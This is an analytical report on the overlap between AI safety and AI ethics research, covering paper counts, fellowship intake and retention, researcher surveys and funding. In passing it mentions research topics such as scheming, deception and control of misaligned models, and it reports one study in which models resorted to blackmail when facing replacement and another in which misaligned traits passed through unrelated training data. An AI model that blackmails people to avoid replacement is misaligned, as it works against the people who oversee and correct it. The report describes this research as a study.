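Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics, though the amount of hostility is less clear than its source. This count fits Häggström's impression that complaints about the other camp come mostly from ethicists. Some of the ethics papers argue that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others make the familiar complaint that such fears distract from present harms. Safety papers more often mention ethical concerns alongside their own without examining them.

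### Problems on both sides

Many papers that ignore the other field still study similar problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up 60 categories of risk from the ethics papers and 56 from the safety papers, then looked for papers from one field that fitted the other's categories. They did not check these labels against an independent judgement. The overlaps include opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented training data, malicious use and systems that fail when conditions change.

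Researchers in the two fields usually study a shared problem with different aims. When models are opaque, ethics researchers ask whether people rejected by an automated system get an explanation they can act on. Safety researchers try to work out what is happening inside the model so that they can monitor or control it. Ethics researchers worry that poor benchmarks can hide unfair outcomes, while safety researchers worry that such benchmarks can miss dangerous capabilities.

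Papers that engage seriously with the other side tend to do so on questions of values. About 31 per cent of the bridging papers discuss moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. A typical bridging paper takes a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, and discusses whose preferences the model should learn. Bridging and confrontational papers also both cover catastrophic risk. About 44 per cent of each group discuss how to anticipate catastrophe and whether the usual framing of it is right.

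So far, exchanges between the two fields have produced arguments about aims and governance, but hardly any joint technical work. None of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones proposed work on robustness against attacks, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. This matters if the fields are to help each other, because robustness is one of the technical subjects they share.

### Separation and displacement

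Both the fear of dilution and the hope of mutual benefit assume that the two groups affect each other. If existential-risk researchers rarely work with people who study present harms, newcomers who study those harms can't easily draw them away from their problems, take up their time, pass on what they learn, or be persuaded to work on existential risk. In the previous section's model, such separation suggests that drift and conversion are both low. More newcomers would then reduce existential risk's share of the field but leave the amount of work on it roughly unchanged.

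That inference depends on the two fields being separate, and the researchers who publish in both weaken it. Some of them may have moved from one field to the other. Roytburg and Miller pooled each person's papers regardless of date, so somebody who moved from fairness to alignment in 2023 has the same label as somebody who moved the other way or always did both. Sorting each person's papers by date would distinguish these cases, and the data already exist. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of what researchers learn from reading one another. Roytburg and Miller chose it over citations because it is a clearer sign of active collaboration, and they acknowledge that ideas may pass between the fields even where researchers don't collaborate.

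Research groups that never interact can still displace each other by competing for the same funding or conference places. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found that 97 per cent of the safety papers and 66 per cent of the ethics papers appeared at the general machine-learning and language conferences. The two kinds of work therefore pass through many of the same review processes. However, ethics papers remained between 5 and 7 per cent of accepted papers at the ten conferences while safety grew quickly, so there is little sign that one displaced the other from publication overall.

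Silva and Oduro still hold that safety has overshadowed ethics, through money and political influence. They argue that a field that claims to protect humanity decides whose harm counts as a catastrophe, and leaves out racism, particularly anti-Blackness. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11 per cent of the safety abstracts, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts, and none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. Some of this difference follows from their definitions, which class social bias in language models as ethics in most cases. The figures suggest that the two literatures have different subjects, but they cannot show whether safety took money or influence from ethics.

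### How much safety research concerns existential risk

Even a perfect count of safety papers would cover more than work on existential risk. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "explainability", "human feedback" and "guardrails". A paper on explaining a medical classifier and one on machines that resist being switched off can therefore both be classed as purely "safety". The 44.6 per cent is the share of a broad technical field, most of which may be unrelated to extinction.

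The earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, makes the same point from the other direction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from eleven influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the proposal for debate. After screening 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from the references, they kept 383 and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed.

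The most common of the eight kinds was noise and outliers, where a model makes mistakes because its data contain errors or unusual cases. A lack of monitoring, which covers opaque models and privacy violations, was second. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which included the few papers directly about existential risk, along with mathematical work on agents that rewrite their own code or tamper with their rewards. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take these results as a challenge to the idea that AI safety is primarily about existential risk, and prefer to treat AI safety as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering.

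Their search terms account for part of the result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so a search for it will find many papers on noisy data. They excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive, but a safety motive need not concern extinction. They also placed work on misaligned goals under "lack of control enforcement", so some work relevant to existential risk falls outside the smallest group. The review stops in November 2023 and leaves out forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people worried about existential risk publish much of their work. It therefore shows that a large peer-reviewed literature on safety deals with present systems, but it can't show how large the literature on existential risk is.

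The share of papers counted as safety research depends heavily on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro reserved "safety" for work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and put ordinary robustness and explanation in a separate category. When they re-sorted 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers on this basis, only 27 per cent still counted as safety, whereas 81 per cent of the ethics papers kept their label. Estimates for a single year also differ. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the neglect of deskilling and addiction as AI risks, put safety at about 12 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, while Silva and Oduro put it at 6.4 per cent for a similar set of conferences.

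Silva and Oduro's narrower category still doesn't isolate existential risk. They found that only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, dealt mainly with four subjects close to the catastrophic scenarios: controlling models that may work against their developers, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks. They remark that this is very little for a field that justifies itself by catastrophe. But the figure leaves out scalable oversight (the problem that debate is meant to solve), agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), and interpretability, which some researchers pursue because they hope to catch a deceptive model. The estimated share of work on existential risk changes greatly when these subjects are counted.

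| What counts as existential-risk work | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks | 28 | 1.3% |
| The above, plus scalable oversight and agent foundations | 178 | 8.2% |
| The above, plus interpretability | 939 | 43% |
| The above, plus alignment training | 1,337 | 61% |

The last two rows are certainly too high as measures of intent, because people also study interpretability to debug products and use alignment training to make chatbots more helpful. The first row is too low, and more so because Silva and Oduro counted only papers in the main programmes of conferences, leaving out workshops, preprints and company reports. Topic labels can't narrow the range much further, so someone would have to read each paper for its stated purpose or ask the people who wrote it.

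## Who enters AI safety, who stays and what they work on

Programmes that train newcomers to AI safety ask applicants about their plans and later check where they went. Their records are the best available evidence on conversion into existential risk work and drift out of it. These records are much more useful for counting people than for finding out which problem each person works on.

### From first course to first job

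Many newcomers start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact accepted 342 of 450 applications for its 2022 alignment course. According to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*, applicants submitted a CV and described their experience in AI safety and their career plans. BlueDot has since automated the comparison of applicants with its criteria. In its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, staff checked whether the application process had picked out the participants whom discussion leaders later praised. They found some agreement but considered such praise a crude proxy for eventual impact.

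University groups are another early step into AI safety, and students mostly decide for themselves whether to join. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the hiring evidence, says the groups reach very large numbers of students cheaply. Kairos, the nonprofit that supports them, had only three employees until that spring. Students who look for career advice at this stage are likely to find 80,000 Hours, which puts power-seeking AI systems first on its list of top problems and AI-enabled power grabs second. It lists catastrophic misuse of AI separately, as an emerging challenge. Neither list includes discrimination or fraud by AI systems.

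The next step is a fellowship, usually about three months of paid research under an experienced mentor. One of the best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), based in Berkeley and London. Applicants to MATS first describe their background and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who apply for experimental work then take one or two standard assessments of their research taste and technical skill, which can include a three-to-five-hour coding test. Finally, mentors review the remaining applicants, often interview them and rank the ones they want. A matching process combines these rankings with the applicants' own.

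An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS, dated 10 May 2026 and published on a website other than MATS's own, gives more detail about the summer 2026 round. About 2,200 people applied, about 600 reached the mentors and about 120 received offers. A language model scored the experimental applicants, giving 50 per cent of the weight to research skills, 35 per cent to technical execution and 15 per cent to soft skills. The research score counted in full only if the applicant's experience matched the research they wanted to join. It was reduced to 85 per cent of its value for adjacent experience and 60 per cent for distant experience, so an applicant with perfect marks and a distant background would score 80 out of 100. If this account is accurate, a fairness researcher who wanted to move into alignment would be at a disadvantage.

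Mentors also determine much of what fellows work on, because each leads a stream with its own research agenda. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability and support more mentors in AI governance. MATS now particularly welcomes policy backgrounds in national security, cybersecurity, US-China relations, biosecurity and nuclear policy. All five suit work on very large harms better than work on harms such as unfair lending. A newcomer with no firm view about which AI risks matter will therefore spend three months on a problem someone else chose, most likely one connected with advanced AI.

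Employers make the final selection. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research organisations look for people who can work with little supervision, because experienced mentors are scarce. A completed fellowship also helps applicants show that they share an employer's mission. In field-building, even junior staff need a deep understanding of existential risk, and the review describes organisations choosing between "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". Commitment to reducing extreme risk seems to matter more in hiring than in admission to the introductory course, which accepted three in four applicants.

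### The intake in 2026

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 and puts acceptance rates below 3 per cent at many programmes. These rates come from its author's own, then-unpublished research. A three-month fellowship in Cape Town had ten fellows and accepted about 1 per cent of applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The figures for MATS's summer 2026 round imply an acceptance rate of about 5.5 per cent.

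One year's 2,250 fellowship graduates are about twice the 1,100 full-time equivalents that McAleese counted in the field in 2025, although that count certainly missed people. Some of the graduates are not new to the field. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 online profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that 12.4 per cent had already done another fellowship. At that rate, about 1,970 of the 2,250 graduates would be first-time fellows.

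The acceptance rates also make the field look more closed than it is, because one person can apply to many programmes. Someone who made ten applications, each with an independent 3 per cent chance, would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one offer. In practice the chances are not independent, because the programmes select for similar skills, so weaker applicants may be rejected by all of them.

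*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships nevertheless admit fewer people than they have room for. If a programme has empty places, an applicant who cares about present harms does not take a place from one who cares about extinction. The two applicants may still compete for a particular mentor, or for the attention of whoever reads thousands of applications.

### Where the graduates go

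The most informative data on fellows come from a 2024 MATS survey, which asked alumni of its first four programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) about their current work. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46 per cent, and 78 per cent of them worked in alignment. Forty-nine per cent of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned), and 29 per cent did independent alignment research.

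A response rate of 46 per cent implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they worked in alignment. The true rate could be as low as 36 per cent (56 of 157) if none of the 85 who didn't reply worked in alignment, or as high as 90 per cent (141 of 157) if all of them did. It is probably well inside these limits, and below the 78 per cent found among respondents if people who had left the field were less likely to reply. If half of those who didn't reply worked in alignment, the rate would be 63 per cent.

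A smaller follow-up gave a lower figure. MATS offers some fellows several more months of support, and 36 people took this up in 2024 after a further round of selection. About five months after it ended, 18 of them replied to a survey or gave an interview. Eleven of the 18 (61 per cent) worked full-time on AI safety, four did some safety-related work and three had no job. Because the other 18 didn't reply, the full-time share of the whole group could be anywhere from 31 to 81 per cent. Most had hoped to work for a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of someone with that plan getting such a job.

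| Group | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, first four programmes | Survey, 72 replies (46%) | 78% in alignment |
| MATS extension fellows, 2024 | Survey and interviews, 18 of 36 | 61% full-time on AI safety |
| MATS alumni who finished before 2025 | None given | 80% in AI safety or security |
| MATS alumni who finished before 2026 | None given | 75% in AI safety or security |
| Alumni of nine fellowships | 647 LinkedIn profiles | About 80% in AI safety |
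| BlueDot's 2022 alignment course | Web search and survey, 342 people | 36% about full-time on AI safety |

MATS gave the 80 per cent figure in a call for applications and didn't explain how it was calculated. The figure covers people in "AI safety/security", a wider category than alignment, so it doesn't show that retention had improved since the 2024 survey. MATS's later figure of 75 per cent also includes people who finished in 2025. The lower figure could mean that some older alumni had left or that the newer graduates had not yet found work.

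Clay's figure of 80 per cent is weak support because he judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety, without a formal definition, and his data could include only alumni who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. He calls the figure directional. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that the true rate across all such fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80 per cent and is probably lower, particularly for short or remote programmes.

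The outcome figures from a 2025 survey of MATS alumni are too unreliable to use here. They come from an analysis on the same unofficial website as the account of the summer 2026 selection, which gives 123 respondents but no response rate. The summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+", but the table beside it shows 83 to 100 per cent for every cohort. Across all cohorts, the table gives about 95 per cent at AI safety organisations and 81 per cent at frontier labs, which would put most respondents in both groups. The summary also lists professional connections and a stronger CV as the benefits alumni mentioned most, while research and technical skill come first in the table. Nobody could tell which version is right without the original replies.

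BlueDot followed up all 342 participants in its 2022 course, including those who didn't answer its survey. It estimated that 18 were already working on AI safety when it accepted them, and that 123, or 36 per cent, were doing so by early 2024. Staff looked for signs of safety work online, so they may have missed some people who publish little.

The courses have since grown, and BlueDot Impact now has more than 10,000 alumni. Nearly 1,000 of them work full-time in AI safety, by the 80,000 Hours estimate mentioned earlier. That is about 10 per cent, compared with 36 per cent of the 2022 class. Part of the difference is that recent graduates have had less time to find jobs and that BlueDot now teaches other courses as well. The larger intake may also include more people with only a passing interest. Even so, about eight times as many alumni have gone on to work in the field as did from the 2022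 class. BlueDot also advertises on its website that 25 per cent of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. If that figure and the 10 per cent figure are both right, these roles must include more than full-time AI safety jobs.

A programme can have high retention without adding many people to the field, because it may have chosen people who would have stayed anyway. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a programme which admits less committed people may lose more of them afterwards, but has more influence on those who remain. If the goal is to win over people who are unsure about the field, a programme that admits many of them and retains 50 per cent of its participants might be more useful than one that admits none and retains 80 per cent.

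### Which problem they work on

None of these sources records both what people worked on before they entered AI safety and what they work on now. MATS's 2024 report has categories for alignment and capabilities but none for near-term harms. Clay and BlueDot count "AI safety" as a single field. An alumna who moved from studying deceptive models to reducing hate speech in a company's chatbot could count as retained in every row of the table.

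BlueDot's data on career plans come closest to a measure of conversion. Of the 105 participants who moved into AI safety after the 2022 course, 85 had already wanted to. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. It did not publish how many participants started with no interest in an AI safety career. Subtracting the 18 already in the field and the 85 who wanted to join and did from all participants leaves at most 239, so at least 8 per cent of the uninterested participants changed their minds.

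That is close to the 10 per cent conversion rate in the main example of the model described earlier, but the two figures concern different people. BlueDot's participants had all applied for a course on alignment, so even those with other career plans were curious about the subject. BlueDot doesn't report whether any of them had previously worked on bias, fraud or other present harms. The conversion rate for researchers established in those subjects remains unknown.

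There is slightly more evidence on movement into capabilities work. In MATS's 2024 survey, only 1 of the 72 respondents (1.4 per cent) said they worked on making AI more powerful. Two more said so in September 2024, after the cut-off for the main results, which brings the total to 3 of 74 (4.1 per cent). One of the three described their job as "Alignment and pretraining". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, so this job combined safety and capabilities work. The rate could be much higher among the 85 alumni who did not reply.

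Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 fellows, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some may have been in policy or security jobs, so this is not a count of capabilities researchers. If 80 per cent of his fellows were in AI safety, about 130 were not, and he does not report what most of them did. A commenter asked him for a breakdown by lab and role because it could change whether a whole programme is judged to be helpful, since a fellowship that trains people for capabilities jobs could increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

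In the first cohort of Anthropic's fellowship programme, over 80 per cent of fellows produced papers and more than 40 per cent then joined the company full-time, according to a copy of Anthropic's 2026 call for applications. The papers were on subjects directly relevant to advanced AI. In one project, described by Anthropic, models from several companies engaged in harmful behaviour such as blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals. In another, a model passed on its traits, including misaligned ones, through training data that had no apparent connection with them. The call for applications does not record which teams the fellows joined or what they worked on afterwards.

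Most of this would be easy to find out. The organisations already contact their alumni and inspect their profiles, so they could also ask each person which harm they most wanted to prevent when they applied, and which harm their current work is meant to prevent. If they repeated the questions every year and reported the response rate, they could estimate both conversion and drift. They would miss people who don't recognise that their work has changed, so someone would also have to read a sample of the research.

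### What AI researchers believe

Surveys of researchers give some idea of what newcomers to AI safety think before they enter the field. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

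Many researchers therefore seem willing to take catastrophe seriously without making it their priority. In the Responsible AI UK survey, only 3 per cent of AI researchers worried most about out-of-control AI. Field also cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40 per cent of respondents saw more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. A newcomer from this population is unlikely to be hostile to work on existential risk, but is also unlikely to choose it without encouragement.

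Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. People in the first cluster tended to know less about safety research. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals will seek similar means.

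Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, in which case teaching people about the risks should persuade them. However, the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

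The survey included a small experiment that tests the idea more directly. Respondents rated nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned of technological dangers, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. A few minutes' reading therefore persuades hardly anyone, though a course lasting several weeks, or three months among people who work on the problem, might do more.

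The response rate was about 10 per cent, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Comparisons with safety researchers are even weaker. Every average score reported for them is a whole number divided by seven, which suggests only seven safety researchers rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

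Interviews can explore people's reasoning but can't measure how common a view is. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers a standard list of questions to draw out intuitions that earlier surveys had found hard to quantify. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) interviewed people from both the safety and ethics communities, who described the two as having similar goals but different methods. It identifies the main barrier between them as access to people and knowledge rather than disagreement about what matters. One interviewee had trouble finding a way into human-centred AI research, which suggests that newcomers may join whichever community is easier to enter. Neither study measured how many people switched between the two kinds of work.

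### How newcomers come to share an outlook

People who fear that newcomers will dilute work on existential risk usually picture them changing the field, but it may also change them. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people concerned with effective altruism, the far future and existential risk became what they call an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it.

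Ahmed and colleagues describe an imagined computer science student whose path into AI safety, they say, closely resembles one that real people take. The student is interested in the ethical consequences of technology and joins a campus group. The student also reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online forums that debate AI and humanity's future. Discussions there about doing the most good persuade the student to pursue a career in reducing risks from AI. The student then joins a company that builds language models and reads safety research from the same forums in the evenings.

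The study examined four places where the community's outlook forms and spreads. Forums and career advisers tell newcomers which problems matter. AI forecasts give the community a common picture of the future, and its research papers turn moral concerns into technical questions. Prize competitions reward outsiders for working on problems the community has chosen. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on the study, adds that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and warns that a close network with its own jargon can become a monoculture.

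If newcomers absorb the outlook in this way, more of them could end up working on existential risk than their initial interests suggest. A student who joined a campus group because they worried about biased software might leave it working on deceptive models. AI ethics would then lose a researcher to existential-risk work, which is what many researchers on present harms complain about.

The study describes a mechanism but does not measure its strength. The student is hypothetical, and Ahmed and colleagues did not compare people's beliefs before and after they joined. A community can also become like-minded by attracting people who already agree with it. BlueDot's figures fit that explanation better. Of the 105 people who entered the field after its 2022 course, 85 had wanted to do so beforehand, so the course persuaded at most the other 20.

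A strong shared outlook can also keep people out. Silva and Oduro call the safety community insular and cite a critique by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace the community's ideas to the eugenics movement. Someone who accepts that account is unlikely to apply for a fellowship, however well the mentors treat newcomers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues more mildly that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, and perhaps gave up some of its strengths. Such insularity protects the share of people who work on existential risk but limits how many researchers from other fields the community can convert.

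Most of this evidence comes from programmes with a clear focus on advanced AI, and newcomers to a broader programme might not adopt the same priorities. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, invites work on the safety of both existing and future systems and lists privacy among its subjects, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*. People studying privacy will therefore be in the same programme as people studying how to align more capable models. Surveying both groups about their priorities at the start, at the end and a year later would give a first direct estimate of how many people in each group shift towards the other's priorities.

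## Competition for money, mentors and jobs

Newcomers who keep their own priorities and don't change anyone else's can still reduce work on existential risk by using up resources it needs. This happens only if both groups draw on the same resource, there is too little of it for everyone, and its supply does not grow with demand. A student who studies biased hiring software under a sociologist takes nothing from alignment research, because no alignment researcher wanted that supervisor. Two groups can share a funder without harm if the funder has more money than it can find uses for. A shortage may also be brief if higher demand soon brings in more supply.

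### Too few supervisors

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about who they needed to hire and what stopped them. Plenty of talented junior researchers were entering the field, but technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before supervision gets worse, so more money alone doesn't let an organisation hire more people. Many organisations therefore hire only people who can set their own research direction and work with little help.

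The shortage also affects hiring. Organisations that can't risk a bad hire rely on a recommendation from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate, and give less weight to interviews, credentials and even publications. This would put an established fairness researcher at a disadvantage, since the people who could vouch for her mostly work in another field.

Some of the larger organisations did not have this problem. They had room to grow, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and he did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that BlueDot's research also found a shortage of senior people, but warns that most published evidence on hiring comes from a few organisations, including MATS.

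### What happens to 120 places

The unofficial analysis of MATS's selection for summer 2026 gives about 2,200 applicants, 120 places and 100 mentors, or 1.2 places per mentor. In an invented split, a fifth of the applicants (440 people) want to study near-term harms and the other 1,760 want to work on existential risk. If those 440 had not applied, existential-risk applicants would have filled all 120 places.

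If the number of mentors stays at 100 and each group gets places in proportion to its applicants, near-term harms get 24 places and existential risk gets 96, down from 120. The loss of useful work on existential risk is probably smaller than this 20 per cent drop in places, because the 24 people who miss out would have been the weakest of the 120, provided that the selection process ranks applicants accurately.

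But MATS doesn't share out places this way. Mentors rank their own applicants, so a mentor who studies deceptive models need not accept a project on fair lending. If all 100 mentors keep to existential risk, all 120 places go to work on it. That number drops to 96 only if 20 mentors start supervising work on near-term harms. Some of the existential risk places may go to people who would rather have studied something else, and who might either change their minds or leave afterwards and waste the supervision.

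Newcomers may also bring mentors of their own. Without the newcomers, the 1,760 existential-risk applicants would have had a 6.8 per cent chance of a place. Giving the 440 newcomers the same chance takes 30 more places and therefore 25 more mentors. The programme then has 150 places. Existential-risk applicants still get 120 of them, but their share falls to 80 per cent. If the newcomers bring only ten mentors and MATS divides the places in proportion to applicants, existential-risk applicants lose 14 places.

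| Case | Mentors | All places | Existential-risk places |
|---|---|---|---|
| No near-term applicants | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Same mentors, places in proportion to applicants | 100 | 120 | 96 |
| Same mentors, all keep to existential risk | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Ten new mentors, places in proportion | 110 | 132 | 106 |
| 25 new mentors, places in proportion | 125 | 150 | 120 |

Crowding at the earlier stages of selection matters much less. About 600 applicants reached the mentors that summer. If a fifth of them had wanted to study near-term harms, the mentors would still have had 480 applicants who wanted to work on existential risk, for 120 places.

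### Who pays for each kind of work

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until that November, gives away money mainly on behalf of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists eleven philanthropic funders. Its figures, which are often best guesses, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives to another. The table below shows the five largest funders and Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations concerned mainly with present harms.

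| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Work on catastrophic risks from AI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | AI safety, mostly by advising large donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
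| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly existential risk, with smaller budgets for fairness and freedom |
| Humanity AI | Launched in October | Over $18 million announced by May | Democracy, workers' rights, education and journalism |

The 2026 figures are uncertain. The Bulletin calculated Longview's by doubling what Longview moved in the first half of the year. Coefficient's billion may not all be for AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI grantmaking there, gave that sum for AI alone in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), but a hiring notice from Coefficient Giving (2026) gives the same sum for AI safety and biosecurity together. Two months before Muehlhauser's post, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not grow dramatically that year.

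Research on present harms has different and mostly smaller backers. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Packard, have committed $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of what the Bulletin's funders expect to give in 2026, and it has to cover the arts as well as AI policy. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. Another $3 million goes to a programme of community discussions about AI in libraries, and $10 million to an open call for applications. Universities and governments also support research on present harms, so the funding gap between the two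 kinds of work is probably narrower than these sums suggest.

Research on present harms and work on existential risk have different main donors, so most newcomers who study present harms don't take money from existential-risk work. The two do compete for money from funders that support both, such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which appoints evaluators to three tracks (Main, Freedom and Fairness). Each evaluator estimates how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator. Two of the three Fairness evaluators in 2025 were Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár, who wrote the literature reviews described earlier.

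The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommended grants, well over the fund's estimate of $10–20 million. The Main evaluators directed $15 million, above their expected range, while the Fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million, a little below theirs. These figures show no sign that the Fairness track took money from work on existential risk, though nobody knows what Tallinn would have given without the extra tracks.

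The track a grant came from is a poor guide to what it paid for. The Fairness evaluators gave $170,000 each to a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell and to FAR AI, which does technical safety research. They gave another $318,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, so over a quarter of their money went to two organisations from the safety community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky, now works on existential risk, but it got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the Freedom track. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classes 86 per cent of the year's funding as AI work, but that category doesn't separate near-term harms from existential risk either. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* again set a separate budget for fairness, of $2–4 million, compared with $10–20 million for the Main track.

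The OpenAI Foundation funds both kinds of work through one programme. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, says the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, for purposes ranging from keeping control of AI models to studying AI's effects on young people. Money granted for one purpose could have gone to another. But the foundation is unlikely to run short of money soon. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, estimates its stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion.

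Competition for money may be more of a problem for researchers on present harms than for those on existential risk. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading scientists on reducing risks from AI. The first $300,000 came from a budget for special initiatives, but the $150,000 for 2026 came under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", where groups working on present harms would also look for support. The sum is small, but researchers on present harms depend on funders with much less to give than those who fund existential-risk work, and an existential-risk group that applied for Humanity AI's $10 million would be competing with them for scarce money.

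Companies and governments pay for both kinds of work outside these totals. Olson reports that Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares in a charitable fund but says its safety research will stay inside the company. Anthropic has mentioned AI's effect on jobs as one possible use for the fund. OpenAI commits $5 million to a present-day concern in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). Public money for "safety" can also fund either kind of work, as it could under the US AI Safety Institute's broad remit. Finding the public total for each kind would require splitting such budgets by purpose.

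Far more money may become available. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged shares worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and those shares could lose value before then. Pollard also cites an estimate that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy for all causes. If 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would roughly double the 2026 total.

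### Grantmakers' time

Funders need people to decide where the money goes, and Coefficient writes in its hiring notice that its "biggest bottleneck is people, not funding." *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct over $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. He writes that if Coefficient hires one fewer person, the money usually stays in an account for another year.

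Readers of his post doubted this. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions of dollars using temporary evaluators who spend a month or two on the work. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation may want a wider range of donors, may have uses for more money that fall below Coefficient's bar, or may be waiting for staff to review it. He added that his team increasingly spends its time looking for founders and helping them start new organisations, which takes longer than judging applications.

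Another reader estimated that there were 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, and thought 28 people per grantmaker didn't seem like many to handle. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was too low and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work in the field if funded. The reader was unpersuaded and suggested that if money is plentiful, some grantmakers should perhaps do direct work instead. Staff time limits how quickly Coefficient can spend, but the exchange doesn't settle whether this is because it has too few staff or because its way of making grants is demanding.

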